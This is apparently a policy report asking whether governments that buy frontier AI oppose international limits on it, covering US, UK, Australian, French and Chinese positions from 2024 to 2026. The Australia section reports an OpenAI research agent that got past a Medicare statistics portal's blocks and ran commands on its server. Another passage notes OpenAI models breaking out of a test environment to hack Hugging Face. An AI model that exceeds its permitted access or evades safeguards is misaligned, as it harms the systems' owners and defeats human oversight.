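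Michael concluded that the Pentagon needs several models at once. He asked what would have happened if the only model on the classified networks had been one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", since the leading model changes every month or even every week. This stated worry had little to do with usage policies. Having several suppliers protects the military against falling behind and also makes the next dispute over contract terms less dangerous.

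This worry about falling behind depends on other models continuing to improve. If every developer stopped improving its models at the same time, no supplier could fall behind the others, and relying on a single model would be safer than it is now. Michael clearly wants the best model available, but his remark does not show that he has work that needs a better model than any that exists.

Wanting the newest model makes trust harder. Anthropic cannot change a deployed Claude model, so a customer content with a fixed version could test it once and keep it. A customer that wants each new model within 30 days has to judge each one for anything unacceptable the developer has trained into it. The D.C. Circuit based its ruling partly on what future updates might contain. The Pentagon controls when it installs updates, but its own parity rule pushes it to install them quickly.

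Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who criticised the one-dollar licences, considers the lack of audit rights the larger failure in the affair. An audit right lets a customer check a supplier's product and records. Michael had warned of a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors, and a right to inspect how Anthropic trained and tested Claude would have addressed that fear more directly than a ban. It would not have settled whether the military may use a model for autonomous weapons, and inspectors can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its training records. But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and the Pentagon now has the same problem with several suppliers.

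## What has the United States said about limits at home and abroad?

After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon sought the newest models for the military's own use. In international forums, American officials have mostly given other reasons for rejecting limits on AI, above all prosperity, national sovereignty and rivalry with China. The government discusses its own use of AI in orders to agencies but hardly ever in diplomacy.

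American officials often combine three positions that can be held separately. A government may oppose global institutions, such as a UN regulator, but still pass strict laws at home or sign a treaty with one rival. It may oppose binding rules but still welcome voluntary ones. Or it may want AI capabilities to keep growing, and would then object to any effective limit, whoever wrote it. Only this last position would follow directly from a government's need, as a customer, for better models.

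### Frontier models as a security asset

President Biden made an early version of the security case on 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. He told agencies to adopt AI "with responsible speed" or risk losing ground to strategic competitors. He compared AI with radar and nuclear propulsion, but noted that most progress in AI had happened outside government. He also expected general-purpose models to replace many of the agencies' specialised tools, which gives agencies a practical reason to buy such models.

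Biden made it national policy to promote progress in American AI development. One of his reasons was that leadership would help security by "enabling applications directly relevant to the national security mission". This is close to a customer's argument for AI growth, although he also mentioned economic growth and the need to avoid strategic surprise.

He also, however, asked the government's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. He made international AI governance one of the memorandum's three objectives, and wrote that American success would depend partly on leadership in "developing effective global norms". He did not propose limits on training, but he evidently saw no conflict between heavy government use of AI and international rules for it.

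The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a quotation from President Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan as an effort to keep American supremacy in a race with China. The plan also calls for government use of AI, in the armed forces to preserve military superiority and in civilian agencies to serve the public more efficiently. But growth is a means to dominance, which is relative, so if China stopped improving its models, the United States could dominate with slower growth of its own.

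Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wants national security staff to have the most advanced frontier models "without delay", and gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that staff no longer have worse models than the public. Like the Pentagon's model parity rule, this goal would be easier to meet if public models stopped improving. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says agencies must adopt AI faster "to meet surging demand".

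NSPM-11 also contains the most direct official language about dependence. In it, Trump orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that "our men and women depend on for their missions", and he blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". His remedies are contract clauses, several suppliers and a secure supply chain, all of which protect access to working models without requiring the next model to be better.

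He also wants the government to help protect developers' most advanced technology, for example by sharing intelligence on threats and helping to vet staff. Weapons manufacturers already receive some support of this kind. The proposal treats a frontier developer as part of the defence industry, even though very little of its revenue comes from government contracts.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the move from Biden's memorandum to Trump's NSPM-11 as one from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". But Biden also wanted faster procurement, so the two presidents were closer on government use than this suggests. They differed more on international governance, which Trump dropped as an objective. The only diplomatic task in NSPM-11 is a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI. Government demand for frontier models is therefore compatible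 with seeking global rules or not, though that demand had grown a good deal by the time Trump wrote.

The administration's later term, "super intelligence", adds no new reason for government use. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that a week later he ordered agencies to use the new term where the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days.

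Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the administration also applies it to the chatbots that agencies use now. An official who rejects control of superintelligence may therefore be rejecting control of any AI. In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the White House justified the name partly by what AI can do for science and medicine. The statement is promotional and treats growth as good in itself, which the security documents mostly do not.

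### Does securitisation explain the American position?

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security* (1998). In their account, a speaker can attempt this, but it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the threat and the exceptional measures.

Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that once the administration treats American technological primacy as a national security imperative, it can describe any slowing of American AI development as strategically dangerous. Trump's language in the Action Plan fits this argument well, since the threat it describes is that a rival will win the race.

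The exceptional measures are harder to find. The Pentagon provides some examples, such as Hegseth's threat to legally compel Anthropic to supply Claude. But in the debate over limits, the administration mainly uses the security argument to justify *not* adopting new rules, which is hardly an exceptional measure. The idea seems to explain American military procurement better than American diplomacy.

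The Senate and the courts have not fully accepted the argument either. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Courts have split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.

Supporters of limits also describe a grave threat and ask for unusual measures, so both sides could be securitising AI. Trump accepts the danger of losing to China but has called the existential danger from AI itself a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Biden described competitors in much the same language but supported international governance. Describing AI as a security matter does not determine which policy a president will choose, so it can be only part of the explanation.

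### Paris and New Delhi

The table lists the main American statements in international forums since 2025. Its last column covers only the government's own use of AI, not adoption by businesses or other countries.

| Date | Forum and speaker | Position | Joint text | Own use given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance | Opportunity before safety | The US did not sign | Only in passing, as national security |
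| 20 February 2026 | New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios | "We totally reject global governance of AI" | The US apparently endorsed it | Not in the quoted remarks |
| 22 September 2026 | UN General Assembly, President Trump | Will not "stifle growth" | None | Not in the quoted remarks |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council, Kratsios | "Not a reason to pause its further development" | None | Not in the quoted remarks |
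| 25 September 2026 | US–China summit | Agreement to talk about AI | Dialogue and incident channel | No |
| 19 November 2026 | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), Trump | Against "any form of globalist regulation" | Non-binding leaders' text | Not in the quoted remarks |

Vance spoke at the Paris summit four months before the Pentagon signed its first prototype agreement with a frontier developer. He warned that restricting AI development would paralyse a promising technology, so he was defending growth as well as objecting to a global regulator. He listed national security among AI's uses, alongside jobs and health care, but said little about what American agencies needed. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration.

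Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi a year later. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) credits Vance with moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Common Dreams quotes Kratsios as arguing that AI adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He was objecting to global institutions, and perhaps to heavy regulation of any kind, but he did not explicitly reject a limit agreed among states.

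The New Delhi delegation also wanted other governments to buy American AI. It included the under secretary of commerce, William Kimmitt, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a plan to supply allies with "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies". The United States was acting less as a customer than on behalf of American companies seeking customers, and global rules could make their sales harder.

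Just before the declaration, India's technology minister hoped for more than 80 endorsements, and Common Dreams reported that the United States would apparently not endorse it. The United States appears to have endorsed the final text. That would be consistent with Kratsios's speech, because the declaration was voluntary and created no global regulator. The endorsement would show that Washington will join a general statement about AI, but not that it would accept limits.

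### The United Nations

American opposition to UN governance of AI was already clear in September 2025. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, reports that Kratsios told the Security Council that month that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. His speech a year later also addressed whether development should pause.

France organised the 2026 meeting to discuss malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models, according to Roytburg. Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He was open to binding national rules, however. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that American representatives "will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and he encouraged other countries to do the same.

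According to Anews, a Turkish news channel, Kratsios said the United States had acted to "keep the frontier moving safely and responsibly", and that there was therefore "not a reason to pause its further development". He also saw no need for new forms of international governance to restrain it. Because these objections are separate, he would still see no reason for a pause that a few states agreed to without creating a new institution.

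Kratsios's argument for continuing development depends on the claim that the risks are under control. He cited tests of new models with frontier developers, clearinghouses that coordinate repairs to software weaknesses, and existing law enforcement powers. Someone could accept that these measures are useful but doubt that they are enough, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the developer platform Hugging Face.

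He did mention adoption, saying that a prosperous future depends on "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence", responsible companies and people who refuse to be ruled by fear. Adoption might include use by government offices, but his claim was about national prosperity. In the passages that MeriTalk and Anews quote, he does not mention soldiers, intelligence analysts or civil servants who need better models. If the government opposed limits because it was a customer, he could easily have said so here, though officials may prefer reasons that sound less self-interested.

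Nonzero's commentary *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios has not explained how national sovereignty would protect Americans from disasters that cross borders, such as a pandemic started abroad with a weapon that AI helped design. National regulation alone is a weak answer to this objection because an American law could not stop a foreign laboratory from training or misusing a model. A global regulator might also fail, but the argument would then be about whether it could enforce its rules.

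The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", Roytburg reported. "Growth" could mean growth of the AI industry as well as of what models can do, and he may not distinguish between them. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot". He spoke as the leader of an economy and a rival power rather than as a major buyer of software.

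Before the Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the call. This is weaker evidence than Kratsios's speech, because there was no vote and binding safety measures need not limit training. Their lack of support is still notable because they are the two countries with the most to lose from a limit.

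The General Assembly has also voted on the military use of AI. In December 2024, under Biden, the United States voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain. Late in 2025, under Trump, it voted against one on lethal autonomous weapons, as did Russia. Both resolutions concern how armed forces use AI, so a state could vote either way on them without taking a position on whether companies should train larger models. The two votes are also hard to compare over time because their subjects differ.

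### China and APEC

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for opposing a pause on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a public event, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats. This objection would no longer apply if China agreed to pause and the United States could verify it, but Kratsios would still see no need for a pause and Trump would still not want to give up the economic benefits.

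Bessent was due to lead the American side in talks on AI with China that month. The talks were meant to follow up on the May summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping and prepare for Xi's visit to the United States. One report said no AI discussion would take place. The Center for American Progress thought it foolish not to explore the chance for talks, given how fast AI was advancing.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

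This is evidence that Washington will accept some international cooperation on AI. An incident channel could let one government warn the other that an AI agent had escaped control, or ask whether an attack was deliberate. But it would not restrict the training or release of any model, so the United States could use it and still oppose every limit. The channel could matter more later, because the two governments would need some way to share information before they could check each other's compliance with a limit.

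Trump returned to the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The phrase "anything to control and stifle" is broader than "globalist regulation", since it could also cover an agreement between two countries. The newspaper also reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China.

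On the same day, the APEC leaders, including Trump, adopted a joint text that touched on AI. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), a Chinese report, describes it as a roadmap for AI governance, among other things. But the wording was not much of a concession by Trump. China had been expected to push for AI regulation, but the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report.

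APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so the United States could probably have blocked stronger language and probably lost little by accepting the final text. Together with New Delhi, this suggests that the United States will join general statements about AI as long as they are not binding.

### Rules at home

The administration has been more willing to supervise AI at home than its speeches abroad suggest. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gives the government a chance to examine powerful models before their public release. A draft had proposed a 90-day review, but PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the final order cut it to 30 days after industry pushback. The critics included David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

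The difference matters to developers because a 90-day wait could last longer than a new model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, while a 30-day wait usually would not. Either review would delay releases without stopping developers from training more capable models. The reported pressure for the shorter review came from industry and investors, not from agencies that wanted the next model sooner.

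Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Anthropic also praised it for strengthening American leadership in AI. The three developers could welcome the order partly because it was much milder than the draft, but they did not treat government review as incompatible with growth.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and NSPM-11 together as a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies were relatively unrestricted. *Small Wars Journal* described NSPM-11 as a move towards speed. Both descriptions can be right, because the administration wants agencies to adopt AI faster and also wants to know what the models can do.

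The June export restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went further than a review, since it in effect temporarily limited their release. The government that imposed it was using frontier models itself. In September, Trump also boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His administration evidently does not object to restricting models when it chooses which ones to restrict and for how long.

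The administration's best-known voluntary measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities (full name from ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

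Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor also examines them. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Kumari notes that the companies have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, so an audit at one could be much weaker than at another.

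These promises could slow growth if an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a model to fix it. But the companies did not agree to cap computing power or capability, or to stop training under any specified condition. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and the companies still decide for themselves when a problem is fixed.

The accord leaves room for binding rules. According to The Western Journal, the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump signed the accord a week after he promised the General Assembly not to stifle growth. He could keep both commitments, since a law requiring audits would bind developers without limiting how capable their next models can be.

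## Do other governments that buy frontier AI take the same line?

The American government is probably the largest government customer for frontier AI and is among the firmest opponents of global rules. Britain has bought more American AI since 2025 but has also become keener on international safeguards, although it has not proposed a cap or a pause on training. Its example suggests that buying more frontier AI does not necessarily make a government more hostile to limits.

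### British memoranda and British purchases

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, and later that year signed others with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. Such a memorandum records what two sides hope to do together and usually commits neither to pay anything. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a set of "non-binding commitments to explore" such things as the use of advanced models across government. In the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*, the campaign group Foxglove called the agreement "hopelessly vague". Foxglove also worried that public data would help OpenAI train the next ChatGPT, which would make the government a supplier to the company as well as a customer.

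The memoranda led to working products. Anthropic presents an assistant for the government website GOV.UK as one of the main results of its memorandum. The assistant is built with Claude and meant first for job seekers. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) reports that an older tool, GOV.UK Chat, began on OpenAI's technology and now runs on Claude. Officials could evidently change supplier without abandoning the service. Switching was even easier in Redbox, a tool that civil servants use to summarise and draft documents. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reports that Redbox users could choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

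The clearest British purchase is by the Ministry of Justice. An official notice on Contracts Finder, *MoJ Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement* (2025), lists a two-year, £6,753,400 award to the reseller CDW, starting in October 2025. The notice does not mention OpenAI, but Kirkwood's *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (2025) connects the award to the ministry's agreement to use ChatGPT, which followed a pilot. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* presents that agreement as building on the memorandum signed a few months earlier.

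City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape* reported that 2,500 civil servants would get access. If the award covered only them, it would cost about £1,350 per person per year, or £113 a month, well above the $60 a month that Google quoted for its most expensive edition of Gemini Enterprise. The award may cover more people or products, or the ministry may not spend all of it, since the notice gives the contract's value as a range that starts at £1.

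Contracts Finder (2026) also lists £700,000 for six months of AI coding assistants, which the Government Digital Service bought through the reseller Softcat for software teams across the public sector. Together, the two awards come to less than £5 million a year. This is a minimum, because other spending is probably hidden inside cloud and software contracts, as it is in the United States. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the state depends on frontier models to function.

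### What Britain says about limits

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris summit declaration of February 2025, but they gave different reasons. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so the refusal is poor evidence that Britain opposed limits. The Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT award came seven months later, so it cannot have caused the refusal.

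For most of 2026 the British government's line was cautious. In September a Conservative peer asked what talks it was holding on international regulation of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied that Britain regulates most AI systems "at the point of use" and shares information about frontier models with its partners (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Regulation at the point of use does not limit training. On the same day, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had responded to warnings of extinction by urging countries to strengthen their defences.

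Two weeks later, Narayan went a little further in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to act as an isolated island. The government used much the same reasoning to reject a proposed emergency power to shut down AI systems. A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop companies from developing them elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*). This argument against acting alone would be much weaker if other countries acted too.

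Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the strongest British statement on 30 November. He warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

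- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails cover disclosure and inspection, which need not slow anyone down, but the first could become a limit on growth. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had just warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the institute is right, and developers had to prove that people could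 control a model before training it, they could not yet train a much more powerful one.

Burnham did not propose such a test or say what should happen to a developer that fails to keep its systems under control. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which could include a ban on self-improving systems or require very little. The opposition Liberal Democrats had already gone further in October by calling for an immediate pause on developing superintelligent AI and a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

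The government's purchases do not easily explain Burnham's change of tone. He spoke a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled, though investigations were still under way. The Budget had also just put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Some of that money may well buy frontier models for cyber defence, which could give Britain a stronger reason to want good ones. But when Burnham made the case for AI, he spoke generally of health care, jobs and growth, not of what his civil servants needed.

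### Australia and the Medicare portal

The Australian government also uses foreign models, but on a small scale as far as the public record shows. In 2024, several thousand of its public servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. Australia signed the Paris declaration, which did not restrict training. After an OpenAI agent broke into one of the government's websites, Australia's position attracted more notice than it might have otherwise.

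OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

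OpenAI later said that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them.

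The delays in reporting the breach were worse than the theft. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived, a delay for which the government is partly to blame.

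Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported his assurance that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

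The government's response followed the same line. It set up a taskforce to review how agencies handle incidents involving AI and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. It also began a forensic investigation with help from its electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. None of these measures would have kept OpenAI from training a more capable agent. The breach also strengthened the case inside the Labor government for an AI safety law in 2027, which could restrict training or only require faster notice of incidents.

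This was a hard test of the idea that buyers defend AI growth, because OpenAI had done some harm to a government that had used its models. Albanese criticised the company sharply but did not ask for limits. He may have held back because his government depended on OpenAI, or because the breach exposed old statistics rather than patient files. A government that used no AI might have responded to a minor breach in the same way.

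The breach also shows how little protection a government gets from being a customer. OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes, not as a product Australia had bought, so no contract with Services Australia could have governed how it behaved. A country with no AI contracts could have suffered the same intrusion. Only OpenAI's own controls, or rules on how developers test and run models internally, would have addressed the cause.

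### France, Germany and China

France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with Mistral, a Paris developer, so it can use a model that no foreign government controls. That model may be weaker than the best foreign ones. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years. If he is right, the ministry prefers a weaker model it can rely on to a stronger one it might lose, at least for military work. The Pentagon's model parity rule favors capability, but the Pentagon rarely has to choose between capability and reliable access because it can get the strongest models from companies under American law.

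In June 2026, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. These companies may not be frontier developers, since many European companies sell software for searching and organising data. The report is therefore better evidence of where the agencies want their suppliers to be based than of how much frontier AI they use.

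France has done more than most governments to put AI risk on the international agenda. It hosted the Paris summit, signed the summit's declaration (as did Germany), and organised the September 2026 Security Council meeting on malicious use and loss of control. But organising that meeting did not commit France to limiting AI's growth, and French politicians have also pressed for more and faster AI development in Europe.

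Chinese public bodies use domestic models such as DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an office can run one on its own machines without a licence from the developer, and there may be no contract for an outsider to find. Public purchasing records are therefore a poor guide to how much the Chinese state relies on AI. An office with its own copy is also unusually safe from losing access, because the developer cannot retire the copy, the US government cannot block it, and it would still work if every developer stopped training models.

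China has been much more supportive of international AI governance than the United States. It signed the Paris declaration and in July 2025 proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But like the United States, it did not support the September 2026 call by more than 20 leaders for binding safety measures. Both countries make heavy use of domestic models, and neither has accepted a limit on training.

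### Does a foreign customer fear the cut-off more?

Export restrictions can bar a government from using models it buys from another country, a risk the Pentagon does not face with American models. The US restriction of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern.

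According to Realtid's *Trumps stopp av Anthropic chockar hela branschen*, a Swedish report that draws on The Economist, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had told officials about ways around Fable 5's safeguards. The White House thought Anthropic had been slow to fix these weaknesses, which Anthropic said were limited and already known. The order covered even Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners. Several allied governments had spent a long time working Anthropic's models into their operations, according to Realtid.

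The response in Europe was immediate. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The French minister Benjamin Haddad argued that Europe could not remain an open market dependent on technology that others controlled, according to Antena 3's Romanian round-up of reactions, *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, who had resigned that week as Britain's armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back.

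The two models had only just come out, and Anthropic's other models kept working. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Few agencies can have come to depend on Fable 5 before they lost access, so the alarm was mostly about what Washington might do next. The Decoder quotes the computer scientist Konrad Rieck as saying, in a statement published by the Science Media Center, that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons".

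Using several suppliers would not have solved this, because Redbox's three developers were all American and one order from Washington could in principle have stopped them all. OpenAI's offer to store British customers' data on British servers would not have helped either, because a ministry could keep its data and still lose access to the model. The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by adding more American companies, which does much less for a foreign buyer.

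European researchers disagreed about what would help. Rieck wanted Europe to build capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment, backed by credible threats over trade. Geiping pointed out that Europe also lacked the data centres and the electricity.

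A government that is trying to build its own models will probably oppose a limit that stops it before it catches up, but may welcome one that holds back only those ahead of it. A government that relies on contracts has less reason to oppose a limit that applies to everyone, as long as it keeps access to whatever models exist. The fear of losing access doesn't make either government want the frontier itself to advance.

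Britain's access to new American models came into doubt for a second time in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, its director wrote in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute tests models rather than buying them, but its access also depends on the US government.

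The request came while Burnham was in New York seeking a "single set of global principles and standards" (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The White House had reversed it by 11 October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Asked the next day whether British safeguards were futile without American cooperation, Narayan said Britain would "go further" than its allies where it had to (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*). Burnham called for the Manchester Compact seven weeks later.

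The threat of losing access did not stop Britain from speaking up, although it may have affected what Burnham proposed. His guardrails give the institute a central role, which requires American models to test. A British demand for a pause would have put that access at greater risk. There is no direct evidence that he considered this.

Foreign buyers seem to fear a cut-off more than limits. European governments protested within days when they lost access to two new models, and none of the governments discussed here has publicly opposed an international limit on the ground that its own agencies need better models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cut-off happened, while no government has proposed a detailed limit. If one did, buyers might object more.

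### The buyers compared

| Government | Depth of purchase | Main suppliers | Position on limits, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wide access, military and civilian; small known obligations per contract | Domestic | Rejects global governance and a pause; accepts voluntary controls and some national rules |
| United Kingdom | Moderate; two published awards worth under £5 million a year | Foreign (American) | Wants international guardrails on human control; no cap or pause |
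| France | Military agreement with Mistral; spending unclear | Domestic, for the armed forces | Promotes international talks on risk; no known support for a cap |
| Germany | Intelligence agencies reportedly work with European firms; depth unclear | European, at least in part | Signed the Paris declaration; position on limits unclear |
| Australia | Apparently shallow; Copilot trial | Foreign (American) | Considering a national AI safety law; no cap or pause |
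| China | Apparently wide, but poorly documented | Domestic | Favours global governance; did not back the 2026 call for binding safety measures |

Of the six governments, the United States has the most extensive documented purchases of frontier AI and is also the firmest opponent of global rules. There would be a one in six chance of this overlap even if purchases were unrelated to a government's position. China weakens the pattern, since its public bodies seem to use AI widely and it favours global governance.

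Governments' positions match where their suppliers are based somewhat better than how much they buy. The United States and China have the leading developers, and neither backed binding safety measures. Britain and Australia buy from abroad and are at least considering new rules. But this pattern could reflect a wish to protect a national industry or beat a rival, which have little to do with being a customer. France is a partial exception because it has a domestic supplier, Mistral, and takes an active interest in loss of control, though Mistral is not among the leading developers.

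The larger problem is that the governments' positions hardly vary. None of the six is known to support a cap or a pause on training, whether it buys a lot of AI or very little. The sample also depends too much on what governments publish. Britain takes up so much of the comparison because it publishes contract notices and parliamentary answers, while China may rely on AI far more and publish much less about it. A better test would be to take every government with a clear position on limits, including those that buy almost no frontier AI, and check what each had bought beforehand.

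## Does buying explain these positions?

### Which came first?

The United States took its position before it made its large purchases, so those purchases can't have caused it. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned against restricting AI development. This was four months before the Pentagon's first prototype agreement with a frontier developer and six months before the one-dollar licences. The policy behind his speech was slightly older. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) notes that Trump revoked a Biden directive on AI oversight and ordered a plan to sustain American dominance soon after he took office in January 2025.

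Some intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, so the government was already a small customer. But they started under Biden, who wanted global norms for AI. The American position changed under the next president, although the agencies kept using much the same technology.

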